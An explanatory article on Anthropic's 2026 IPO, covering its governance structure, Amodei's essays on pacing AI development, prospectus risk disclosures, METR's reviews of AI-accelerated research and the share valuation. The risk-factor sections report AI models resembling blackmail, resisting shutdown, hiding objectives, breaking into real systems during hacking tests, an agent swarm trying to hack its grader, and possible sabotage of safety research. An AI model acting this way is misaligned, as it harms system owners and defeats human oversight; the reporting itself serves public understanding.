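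A lawsuit would also be hard to win. A director generally meets the duty by making an informed decision, without a personal interest in it, that a person of sound judgment could have approved. A court would probably accept a board's decision to release a risky model after considering the danger, or to delay it at great cost.

According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an earlier LessWrong post, the trust agreement can also be enforced by the company and by shareholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough. The people the Trust is supposed to protect are again not listed among those who can enforce it.

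Public benefit status doesn't guarantee that Anthropic will put safety before profit, or specify how much profit it should give up. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. She also worried that people in Silicon Valley might be too sure of their good intentions to measure that benefit properly. Delaware requires the company to report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has pursued its purpose, but lets it choose the measures.

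The status is not necessarily permanent either. Since 2020, Delaware has allowed a company to give it up with the approval of its board and a simple majority of votes, unless its charter requires more.

Other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva, offer little guidance because they are much smaller than Anthropic and their products pose no comparable risk.

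### The case for insulating the company

Anthropic argues that a developer of dangerous technology may sometimes have to disappoint its shareholders. An ordinary listed company that delayed its best model for six months might face a campaign to replace its directors. Anthropic's founders and trustees can ignore such a campaign because it cannot succeed without their support.

Neela Hummel, a financial planner whose firm also has a social purpose, welcomed the separation of "economics and stewardship" in a comment reproduced in *Neela Hummel on Anthropic* (How Is Incorruptible Going?, 2026). On this view, investors can share in the profits without deciding how to develop AI, which buying stock doesn't qualify them to do.

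Founder control is also common, and investors in technology companies have often done well under it. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. According to data from Jay Ritter, since 1980 technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years of trading, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. However, the most promising companies are the ones whose founders can insist on keeping control, so the figures don't show that the share structure caused the gains.

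Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation might lead some investors to pay less. Even if it did, demand from other buyers was strong enough for Anthropic to sell its shares above the planned price range.

### Too much power for the founders

In *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, Kedrosky (2026) summed up the arrangement as "Shareholders Supply Capital, Not Control". Anthropic told buyers of Class A stock that they generally could not affect any shareholder vote or board election, "regardless of how they vote".

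Mark Zuckerberg similarly holds more than half the votes at Meta with less than 15% of the shares. Anthropic divides that power among seven people and gives most board seats to somebody else, which makes it harder for one founder to act alone. But the founders include a brother and sister who hold the two top jobs, and all seven have worked together for years. It would take a serious falling-out for four of them to vote against Dario Amodei.

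Shareholders may gain little control when the founders leave. KSL reports that once the Class F share ends, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Companies once used such boards to discourage hostile takeovers, because a bidder can replace only about a third of the directors each year. Most large American companies now elect the whole board annually.

Some governance specialists worry about giving power to a mission-driven body that investors can't remove. The law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that it was ill-considered to let the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's keep an independent board after the consumer goods company Unilever bought it, because the independent directors could harm Unilever's business and were hard to remove. When Ben & Jerry's moved to stop sales in Israeli-occupied territories in 2021, seven US states withdrew almost $1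 billion of pension money from Unilever.

Anthropic's trustees could impose losses on shareholders in much the same way. Fried's objection rests on the assumption that the main aim is to avoid such losses, but the Trust exists partly so that Anthropic can accept them.

### Too little power for the Trust

Critics concerned with safety have the opposite complaint, that the trustees could do too little in an emergency. Gadinis told Ortutay that trustees who disagree with management would have to remove directors, and might not be able to remove a majority. Removing them could take too long if the dispute were about a model due for release the next day.

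Frazier found nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires such a release to go to the board. The board does have a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell, both of whom the Trust appointed. OpenAI's written arrangements are clearer. Its foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business, and the foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

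Stronger legal powers don't guarantee that anyone will use them. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he returned within days, after investors objected and nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. An independent review later found that the board had dismissed him because of a breakdown in trust rather than concern about safety, but the episode still showed how hard it is for a board to remove a chief executive whom the staff want to keep.

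Anthropic's trustees could face the same problem. The company's employees own stock, so many of them have a strong financial interest in its growth. But they also joined a company that describes safety as its purpose, so some might support the Trust in a dispute. The trustees have an advantage over many directors of OpenAI's foundation, who also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker it would be hard for such directors "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

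Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, which may have preserved the company's purpose but makes the trustees' independence harder to judge. The Trust has also been slow to fill vacancies on the board and among its own members. Seats left empty for months leave it with fewer votes when it needs them, though the delays don't prove that it would give way under pressure.

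Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. That could take decades, but Dario Amodei has said extremely powerful AI may be only a few years away. If Amodei is right, the founders will still have their 50.1% when Anthropic faces its hardest safety decisions.

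## Safety warnings and the pitch to investors

On 12 September 2026, six weeks before Anthropic published its prospectus, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. Anthropic was then preparing to sell as much as $100 billion of stock, largely to build more powerful AI. Amodei saw no contradiction, because he wanted the industry to slow down together and did not promise that Anthropic would do so alone.

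### What Amodei asked for

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program grading its work. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

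The essay proposed three steps. Every leading AI company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to its work to check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development. Democratic governments would also seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as it could be verified. Amodei wrote that some agreements between companies would need government support because they were legally difficult, presumably under competition law.

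The only promise Anthropic made regardless of its competitors was to let outside evaluators observe its work. It did not commit to working more slowly.

Amodei did not use "pacing" to mean halting the training of new models. He thought the pause some people had proposed in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of that time. They could learn a great deal from the models of 2026, and he believed that even an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

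Many people in the industry agreed. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on controlling the pace of automated research, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Sam Altman and Elon Musk also responded favourably to Amodei's essay.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and was talking about a potential market of $30 trillion, roughly a quarter of the world's yearly economic output. A slowdown that applied to everyone would also help the leader keep its lead. Amodei himself said one advantage of coordination was that companies would not have to sacrifice their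 commercial position.

### Cures and catastrophes in the prospectus

Anthropic made very large claims for AI in its prospectus and the founders' letter that opens it. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes the hope of "curing diseases that have plagued humanity for millennia", including cancer and Alzheimer's. Anthropic also reported that Claude had helped it discover a molecular machine that might be useful for editing genes. It acknowledged that people could misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and immediately pointed to its safeguards.

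Most of the warnings are in the risk factors, the section where a company tells buyers what could go wrong. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at 69,800 words, more than four times as long as Meta's. Anthropic wrote there that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people inside the company shared the concern.

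*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes the more specific warnings. Increasingly independent systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Anthropic's models had also become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives, and the company's ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result".

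AI models, including Anthropic's, had already acted in ways that resembled blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down. Four of Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems while the company was testing their hacking skills. One found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more login details, changed settings and opened somebody's personal information.

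Anthropic found no evidence that these four models pursued goals of their own or tried to escape oversight. If that is right, the models were doing the exercise they had been given, and the company failed to keep it away from real systems. This is less alarming than a model with its own plans, though the difference may matter little to the owner of the hacked system.

Anthropic also warned that an AI catastrophe could cost more than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover. This liability may matter more to investors than the risk of extinction. Extinction would kill people whether or not they owned Anthropic stock, so the risk of it is hardly a reason to pay less for the shares. But after a disaster that killed a few thousand people, the company would still be in business and would face lawsuits.

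### Does the prospectus understate the danger?

Mills called Anthropic's risk factors the wildest in IPO history, while Mowshowitz thought the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He thought it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treated misaligned AI as an ordinary engineering problem. He also thought it understated how much it was willing to give up for safety.

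The two judgments are compatible. The warnings are extreme compared with those of other companies, which is the comparison Mills made, but they look milder beside what the founders have said elsewhere. According to Nolan, Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Sleepy (2026), in *Anthropic伪人公司*, a Chinese commentary on the listing, reports the 25% as Amodei's estimate that things go "very, very badly", which would include disasters short of extinction. Given either account, "could pose" is weak wording for a warning to investors.

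Even the frightening warnings in the listing document tend to end with a business problem, partly because risk factors cover what might hurt the company. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that a flaw in its current models could spread to later ones and grow worse in ways that are hard to detect. The consequence Anthropic gave was that its ability to deploy advanced models "could be adversely affected".

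Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that nobody has to account for the harm to people other than investors. He found that the filing mentions people's overreliance on AI once and never mentions workers losing their skills because they depend on it. He wants the company to also publish a "Public Risk Statement" explaining who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. Anthropic could add this statement to the report it already owes its shareholders as a public benefit corporation.

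### Using AI to speed up AI research

Recursive self-improvement was the first danger in Amodei's essay and is also central to Anthropic's business plan. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan for "closing the loop", in which AI takes over more and more of the work of building better AI. Anthropic also claimed it would lose to competitors if it did not achieve this. According to Sleepy, co-founder Tom Brown used self-improvement as a selling point for the IPO.

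Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and does a growing share of its research, including safety research. Anthropic warned that a misaligned model could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in the training of later models.

The plan and the essay are compatible if people stay in charge of the process. Amodei wrote that companies must pursue self-improvement "very carefully, if at all", which allows for self-improvement under human control. But Anthropic told investors that parts of its organisation might become "difficult for any individual or group of humans to understand and control". It has not clearly distinguished research that AI speeds up from research that people no longer control.

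Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what its models can do, sets "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" as a threshold for extra safeguards. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the threshold is reached if a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the speed at which AI capabilities improve doubles.

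If models used to gain 10 points a year on some measure of ability, Anthropic would have to observe or expect a gain of 20. It would also have to be plausible that AI, rather than more staff or compute, accounted for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend would have to look likely to accelerate further. Doubling each researcher's output would not be enough by itself, because capabilities might not improve twice as fast as a result.

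### How Anthropic came to meet its own threshold

In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, and that the company called it plausible that the true figure was higher.

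METR calculated from the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, which is 1.5% below the threshold. That gap is far too small to measure reliably. Anthropic's public wording was accurate, but it gave readers no idea how close the company was to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low.

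METR also studied Anthropic's progress up to October. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup. Across that range, a year's worth of the earlier progress would take about four to nine months.

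In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. She calculates that if the acceleration keeps reinforcing itself, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But METR's range also includes a much slower process, and the extrapolation ignores possible obstacles.

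Anthropic's own position changed twice in 15 days, during the IPO.

| Date | Document | What it stated about the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | prospectus | Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding it |
| 2 November | first amendment | Anthropic "may imminently meet" it |
| 5 November | METR's review | Anthropic had plausibly crossed it by July |
| 9 November | technical report on the new model Claude Mythos 5.2 | the model had probably not met it, but this was uncertain |
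| 10 November | second amendment | Anthropic had met it, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two entries are consistent because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. A forecast is also a sensible basis for the decision, because the research behind a faster trend is already finished by the time the trend shows up in test results. Anthropic admitted in the first amendment that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only afterwards.

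Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop or slow down. Its policy calls for "eyes on everything", meaning that the company records critical AI development work and uses AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people and models. Anthropic also plans more security research, systematic checks of its models' alignment, and tougher tests of its safeguards, and it will describe its progress in risk reports that outsiders review. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

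After reaching its own warning threshold, Anthropic planned to continue its research and monitor it more closely, which showed investors that it did not intend to slow down alone. The company said it was still evaluating the implications and would report further.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers saw much less of it than METR did. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of an earlier and much smaller review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but removed nothing. Anthropic said it made the November redactions to keep the information from speeding up other AI developers. This is a legitimate safety concern, but Anthropic would also have commercial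 reasons to hide the information from competitors, and outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic also told investors that its positions on how people may use its models had brought it into conflict with the US government. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War (the Pentagon) then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

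In August a federal district court largely agreed with Anthropic that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. A divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

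Amodei said at the opening bell on 19 November that the company would not give in to commercial or political pressure. The Pentagon dispute is the best evidence that it will keep this promise, because Anthropic lost government business and risked further retaliation by refusing. But Anthropic could afford the loss while its other revenue was growing so fast. The dispute was also about what customers may do with the models, and slowing the models' development would be a different and probably much larger sacrifice.

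### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics suspect that Anthropic talks about the danger of AI so much because a product that might overthrow humanity sounds powerful. If AI can soon do most of the work of AI research, it is in fact both dangerous and extremely valuable, and Anthropic told investors both things in the same document.

The length of the risk factors doesn't show how worried the founders were. Investors find it harder to sue over a danger the company disclosed, so Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to list every danger they could think of. They even warned that the company's public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

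Amodei was working on the risks of AI by 2016, five years before Anthropic existed and long before he had a model to sell. He is therefore unlikely to have invented the concern as advertising, even if it later helped to promote the company.

Karpf's criticism would stand even if the warnings were sincere, which Karpf is willing to grant for the sake of argument. Sincerity would also not satisfy the company's critics in the AI safety movement, who take the danger at least as seriously as Amodei does. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that more than 100 people demonstrated outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. They included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered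 Anthropic the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed".

### Shareholders, competitors and money

Critics also expect shareholders to gradually make the company less cautious, even though they can't outvote the founders. Anthropic pays its employees partly in shares and may need to sell more stock to finance its compute. A falling share price would make both harder, so managers have reason to care about it even if no shareholder can remove them.

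Anthropic had already relaxed its rules while it was private, when competition and growth had some of the effects that critics now expect from shareholders. In 2023 it promised not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards were adequate. It later dropped that firm commitment, and Kaplan said that stopping training while others continued would not help anyone. Former employees told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to preserve its safety culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people.

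The listing might even make a pause easier to afford. Suppose that Anthropic stopped selling anything for six months. On its published schedule it would owe its suppliers about half of the $69.8 billion due in the year to September 2027, and its other running costs were about $4.5 billion a quarter:

$34.9 billion + (2 × $4.5 billion) ≈ $44 billion.

After the IPO, Anthropic had roughly $250 billion in cash and short-term investments, more than five times that amount. Delaying one new model would cost far less, because the existing models would keep earning money. Customers who left for a competitor's newer model during the delay would be harder to win back.

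This supports the defenders' main argument, that a careful developer needs enough money to survive a costly decision. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Anthropic calls its whole strategy "a calculated bet". The company reasons that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety among the leaders.

The argument that powerful AI is coming anyway is weaker because a leading company also makes it arrive sooner, both through its own models and by pushing competitors to catch up. Amodei admits this effect in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in late November, but thinks a leader can also pull its competitors towards better practices. For example, when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then usually become more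 interested in that practice.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic's standards are still far too low, and that a company in second place could set an example too. Amodei agrees that this works to some extent, but says the leader has more influence. The strategy therefore works only if the extra influence from being first outweighs the extra speed, and nobody has measured either.

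Defenders can also argue that the listing makes Anthropic more accountable, because US law lets investors sue over false or misleading statements in a prospectus. Anthropic's decision on the safety threshold gives this argument some support. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so without the IPO the public might have learned of it later. But disclosure duties cover what matters to investors, and they did not make Anthropic publish the forecasts behind its decision. Fear of lawsuits could also make a company less frank.

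### Conduct since the listing

In his second essay, Amodei moved from asking for coordination to outlining a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and pace development more generally. He wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken first steps towards following the other principles voluntarily. He still considered a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but added that "we would stop" if Anthropic no longer believed it could build AI safely.

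Two details of the proposal would put Anthropic at some risk. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he does not want compliance with the law to protect AI companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise critical, strongly agrees with both. It will be worth watching how hard Anthropic lobbies for these points, because its record on legislation is mixed. Lansing notes that the company opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed a much weaker one. This slightly understates Anthropic's support for SB 1047, because Amodei wrote after legislators amended the bill that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

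On 4 December Anthropic published its pretraining loss over time, a measurement that AI companies rarely share, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. If a model always gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight, its loss is ln 8, or about 2.08. At one in four, the loss falls to ln 4, or about 1.39.

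Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published his company's figures a month earlier. He proposed that each company commit not to go below a certain loss until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore respect the limit and still make its agents much more capable.

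Kaplan wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", the same qualified position Amodei took in his first essay. He also wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. This slightly weakens the case for raising vast sums, though he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for research.

The exchange with Pachocki is a small example of AI companies encouraging each other to be more open. OpenAI went first, which fits Mowshowitz's argument better than Amodei's. Publishing a curve required little of Anthropic and slowed nothing down. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research is done by AI and how well people oversee it. In it, Anthropic wrote that it would expect the numbers to change if the industry coordinated.

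Anthropic would give better evidence of caution by holding back a finished model while a competitor sells one just as good, or by publishing a critical report from its embedded evaluators with the evidence intact. Critics would have a stronger case if the company loosened its threshold for AI-accelerated research now that the threshold has been met, or if it released a model over the evaluators' objections shortly before reporting quarterly results.

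## From a $2 trillion plan to $83 a share

At the start of November 2026, bankers were working with a valuation of $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion for Anthropic, well below the $2 trillion of early October. By the end of that week, investors were discussing $1.2 trillion. Twelve days later, they bought the shares at a valuation of $1.49 trillion.

### The election and the sell-off

Democrats made large gains in the midterm elections on Tuesday 3 November, and voters in many states backed limits on new data centres. Investors expected closer regulation of AI, and AI stocks fell for two days. On Thursday the Nasdaq had its worst day in 19 months, according to *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026). The Nasdaq 100 lost 6.4%, or about $2.3 trillion of market value, a record in dollar terms.

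The votes on data centres also meant that local limits could delay construction Anthropic was counting on. It had promised its suppliers about $900 billion, much of it for capacity they had yet to build. High interest rates added a slower pressure by making data centres more expensive to finance, and had already helped to keep other companies from listing that autumn.

That Thursday, four people familiar with the investor discussions told Reuters that potential buyers doubted Anthropic could start its roadshow the following week as planned. Some saw $1.5 trillion as the high end of expectations. Reuters' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026) adds that Anthropic might have to offer a bigger discount because investors knew it needed capital. Investors were also waiting for October's revenue figure, which Anthropic had left blank in its latest filing.

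The Wall Street Journal reported the lowest figure the same day. Three large prospective investors told the paper that the price had to come down, and one suggested a valuation closer to $1 trillion. Other potential backers preferred a smaller sale or a delay, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's $1.5 Trillion IPO Faces Investor Pushback Amid AI Stock Selloff*. On Friday Bloomberg put the valuation under discussion at $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion (*Anthropic IPO Valuation Talks Drop to $1.3 Trillion*, 2026).

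Like the sceptics of October, these investors had an interest in talking the price down. Anthropic also needed the money less urgently than they suggested. It had about $131.6 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice what it owed its suppliers over the next 12 months, and could have waited until 2027. But a delay would probably have increased worries about AI companies, and many of Anthropic's suppliers depend on lenders who share those worries.

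### The price range

Late on Monday 9 November, banks received a copy of a filing that offered about 867 million shares at $70 to $80 each, worth up to $69.3 billion. Within hours Anthropic told them the pricing details were inaccurate, but did not say how. On Tuesday it filed a version that offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, worth up to $64.4 billion.

Parekh attributes the change to haggling with investors, but also mentions a Wall Street theory that the plan changed because the first version looked set to beat SpaceX's record. That theory is hard to believe, because even at $80 a share the main offering would have raised less than SpaceX's $75 billion, and Anthropic broke the record the following week anyway.

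The filing also included run-rate revenue for the end of October, which was about $81 billion, up $10 billion from the end of September. That is 14% growth in a month, which would be about 48% over a quarter. This was almost the same as in the third quarter, so growth was no longer slowing.

Jeff Zell, of the research firm IPO Boutique, thought the range was low on purpose, because asking for less than people expect "allows investors to 'bid up' the IPO". Varun Datta, founder of the investment firm Truth Ventures, thought even this price was high and said it already reflected much of Anthropic's future success. Both comments appear in *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026).

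### Why $1.02 trillion and $1.4 trillion were both right

Reuters published both valuations for the same price range. It calculated the lower one from the shares outstanding listed in the filing, while the higher one is fully diluted. At $78 a share, the valuations correspond to about 13.1 billion and 17.9 billion shares, respectively.

The gap is about 4.8 billion shares that did not exist yet. Amazon's remaining convertible notes, which will eventually turn into about 1.55 billion shares, probably account for a third of it. Most of the other 3.3 billion or so should be stock for employees, which comes in three forms:

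- options, which let an employee buy shares at a fixed price
- restricted stock units, which turn into shares once the employee has met certain conditions, usually staying for a set time
- stock that the company has reserved for future awards but not yet granted to anyone.

The reserved stock is the weakest part of the higher valuation. Nobody owns it, and Anthropic may take years to hand it out or may never hand it out. At the IPO price, every billion reserved shares adds $83 billion to the fully diluted valuation. Options and restricted stock units are much firmer promises, so a buyer who ignored them would underestimate how many people will eventually share the company's profits.

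At the final price of $83, the two counts give

13.1 billion × $83 ≈ $1.09 trillion

17.9 billion × $83 ≈ $1.49 trillion.

The second figure matches the one the Financial Times published. Anthropic then sold about 280 million more shares than had been assumed for the range, including those from the underwriters' option. This raised the number of existing shares to 13.4 billion and the basic valuation to $1.11 trillion. Adding the same shares to the larger count gives a valuation of about $1.51 trillion.

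The investor who wanted a valuation near $1 trillion could also have meant either of two share prices, depending on which shares are counted. That valuation is $56 a share on the fully diluted count, far below anything Anthropic offered, but $76 on existing shares, within the range that Anthropic published five days later. The investor probably meant the fully diluted count, because the $1.5 trillion they were rejecting was almost certainly a fully diluted figure. But a reader who compared "$1 trillion" on 5 November with "$1.02 trillion" on 10 November could conclude that Anthropic had accepted the sceptics' valuation.

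### Orders, and a shock at Nvidia

On 12 November, the roadshow's third day, the chipmaker Corvane announced that its chief executive, Daniel Reece, had resigned. The board had been preparing to remove him. It was investigating his affair with a woman whom US intelligence agencies suspected of spying for China.

Nvidia, which makes many of the chips that Anthropic uses, had agreed to buy about $10 billion of stock in the private sale alongside the IPO. The upheaval had no visible effect on orders for Anthropic's shares. People familiar with the sale said the same day that investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were available (The Straits Times, *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources*, 2026). Nvidia went through with its purchase. Its board said on 17 November that it did not intend to bring Huang back, but reinstated him on 23 November, three days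 after the IPO closed (Dotson, *Nvidia reverses course, reinstating Jensen Huang as CEO*, 2026).

By Sunday 15 November, investors had ordered almost seven times the shares on offer. Several had each asked for $10 billion or more, and the company was telling buyers to expect a price at or above the top of the range, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO Draws $10 Billion-Plus Orders, Pricing at Top of Range* (2026). The banks stopped taking orders at 4 p.m. on Tuesday 17 November.

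Investors' final orders came to nearly $500 billion for $81 billion of stock. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders*, warns that such orders are non-binding and padded. A fund that wants $1 billion of stock and expects to get a sixth of what it asks for will order $6 billion. If every investor had asked for three times what it wanted, real demand would have been only about twice the supply.

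Oura's IPO had failed in September even with orders for about five times the shares on offer. Anthropic's order book was stronger because demand held up after the company signalled a price at or above the top of its range. Some buyers had also committed publicly. Brad Gerstner, who runs the investment firm Altimeter Capital, said the firm had asked for $5 billion of stock, the largest request in its 20-year history. But Altimeter already owned Anthropic shares, so it also stood to gain from a successful IPO.

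### Who could buy, and how many shares

The company and its banks decide which investors get shares. Anthropic planned to set aside about 20% of the offering for small investors, compared with the usual 5% to 10%, according to a CNBC report that Parekh cites. Dina reported during the roadshow that people in Europe could also take part. Board members and entities related to them planned to buy up to $303 million of stock, less than 0.5% of the sale.

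If Anthropic kept to its plan, small investors received about $16.3 billion of stock, or 196 million of the 980 million shares in the main offering. The usual proportion would have given them $4 billion to $8 billion. Small investors do not negotiate over the price, so selling them more stock made Anthropic less dependent on the institutions that had been demanding a discount. It also exposed more ordinary people to the stock from the first day, which critics of the IPO had warned about.

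That left about $65 billion for everyone else. If nearly all of the $500 billion in orders came from institutions, they received on average 13 cents of stock for each dollar they ordered, so many of them would still want shares when trading began.

Demand on this scale allowed Anthropic to charge more, sell more, or both. On 18 November it set the price $5 above the top of the range and increased the main offering by 155 million shares. Anthropic registered the additional stock in a supplementary filing that took effect the same day. Compared with the top of the range, these changes brought in another $17.0 billion:

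155 million extra shares × $78 ≈ $12.1 billion

980 million shares × $5 extra = $4.9 billion.

Most of the gain therefore came from selling more stock. To raise the same $81.3 billion from the original 825 million shares, Anthropic would have had to charge about $98.60 a share, and many investors might have withdrawn their orders at that price. The extra shares diluted existing owners only slightly, since they made up just over 1% of the company.

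### The final account

The IPO closed on 20 November. The table is based on Anthropic's closing notice, with each part valued at $83 a share.

| Part of the sale | Shares | Value | Who received the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shares in the main offering | 956,351,354 | $79.4 billion | Anthropic |
| Existing shares | 23,648,646 | $2.0 billion | the founders |
| Underwriters' option | 147,000,000 | $12.2 billion | Anthropic |
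| **IPO total** | **1,127,000,000** | **$93.5 billion** | |
| Private sale to suppliers | 313,253,007 | $26.0 billion | Anthropic |
| **Total** | **1,440,253,007** | **$119.5 billion** | |

Anthropic received $91.6 billion from the IPO and $117.6 billion including the private sale, before fees and expenses. Reports that week gave different totals because they counted different parts of the fundraising. For example, NPR's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) gave a total of more than $107 billion, which includes the main offering and the private sale but not the underwriters' option.

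The private sale was not part of the IPO, so a fair comparison with earlier records has to exclude it. The comparison should also not mix main offerings with totals that include the banks' option.

| Company | Main offering | With the underwriters' option | Basic valuation at the IPO price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | $81.3 billion | $93.5 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| SpaceX, 2026 | $75.0 billion | about $86 billion | $1.77 trillion |
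| Saudi Aramco, 2019 | $25.6 billion | $29.4 billion | about $1.7 trillion |

Anthropic holds the record on both measures of money raised, by 8% to 9%. Comparing its $119.5 billion with SpaceX's $75 billion would mix the two measures and overstate the lead as almost 60%.

Anthropic's IPO was the third largest by valuation, behind SpaceX's and Aramco's. Fortune ranked it second, according to *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026). But Aramco was worth about $1.7 trillion at its IPO price, more than Anthropic on either share count. Anthropic raised far more money than Aramco because it sold a much larger stake, about 8.4% of its existing shares compared with less than 2%.

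### Why the price ended below October's talk

The table converts each valuation under discussion into a share price, using the fully diluted count of 17.9 billion shares.

| Date | Valuation | Price per share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October | $1.8–2 trillion | $101–112 |
| After the investor day, until early November | $1.4–1.5 trillion | $78–84 |
| 6 November | $1.2–1.3 trillion | $67–73 |
| 10 November (published range) | $1.26–1.4 trillion | $70–78 |
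| 18 November (final price) | $1.49 trillion | $83 |

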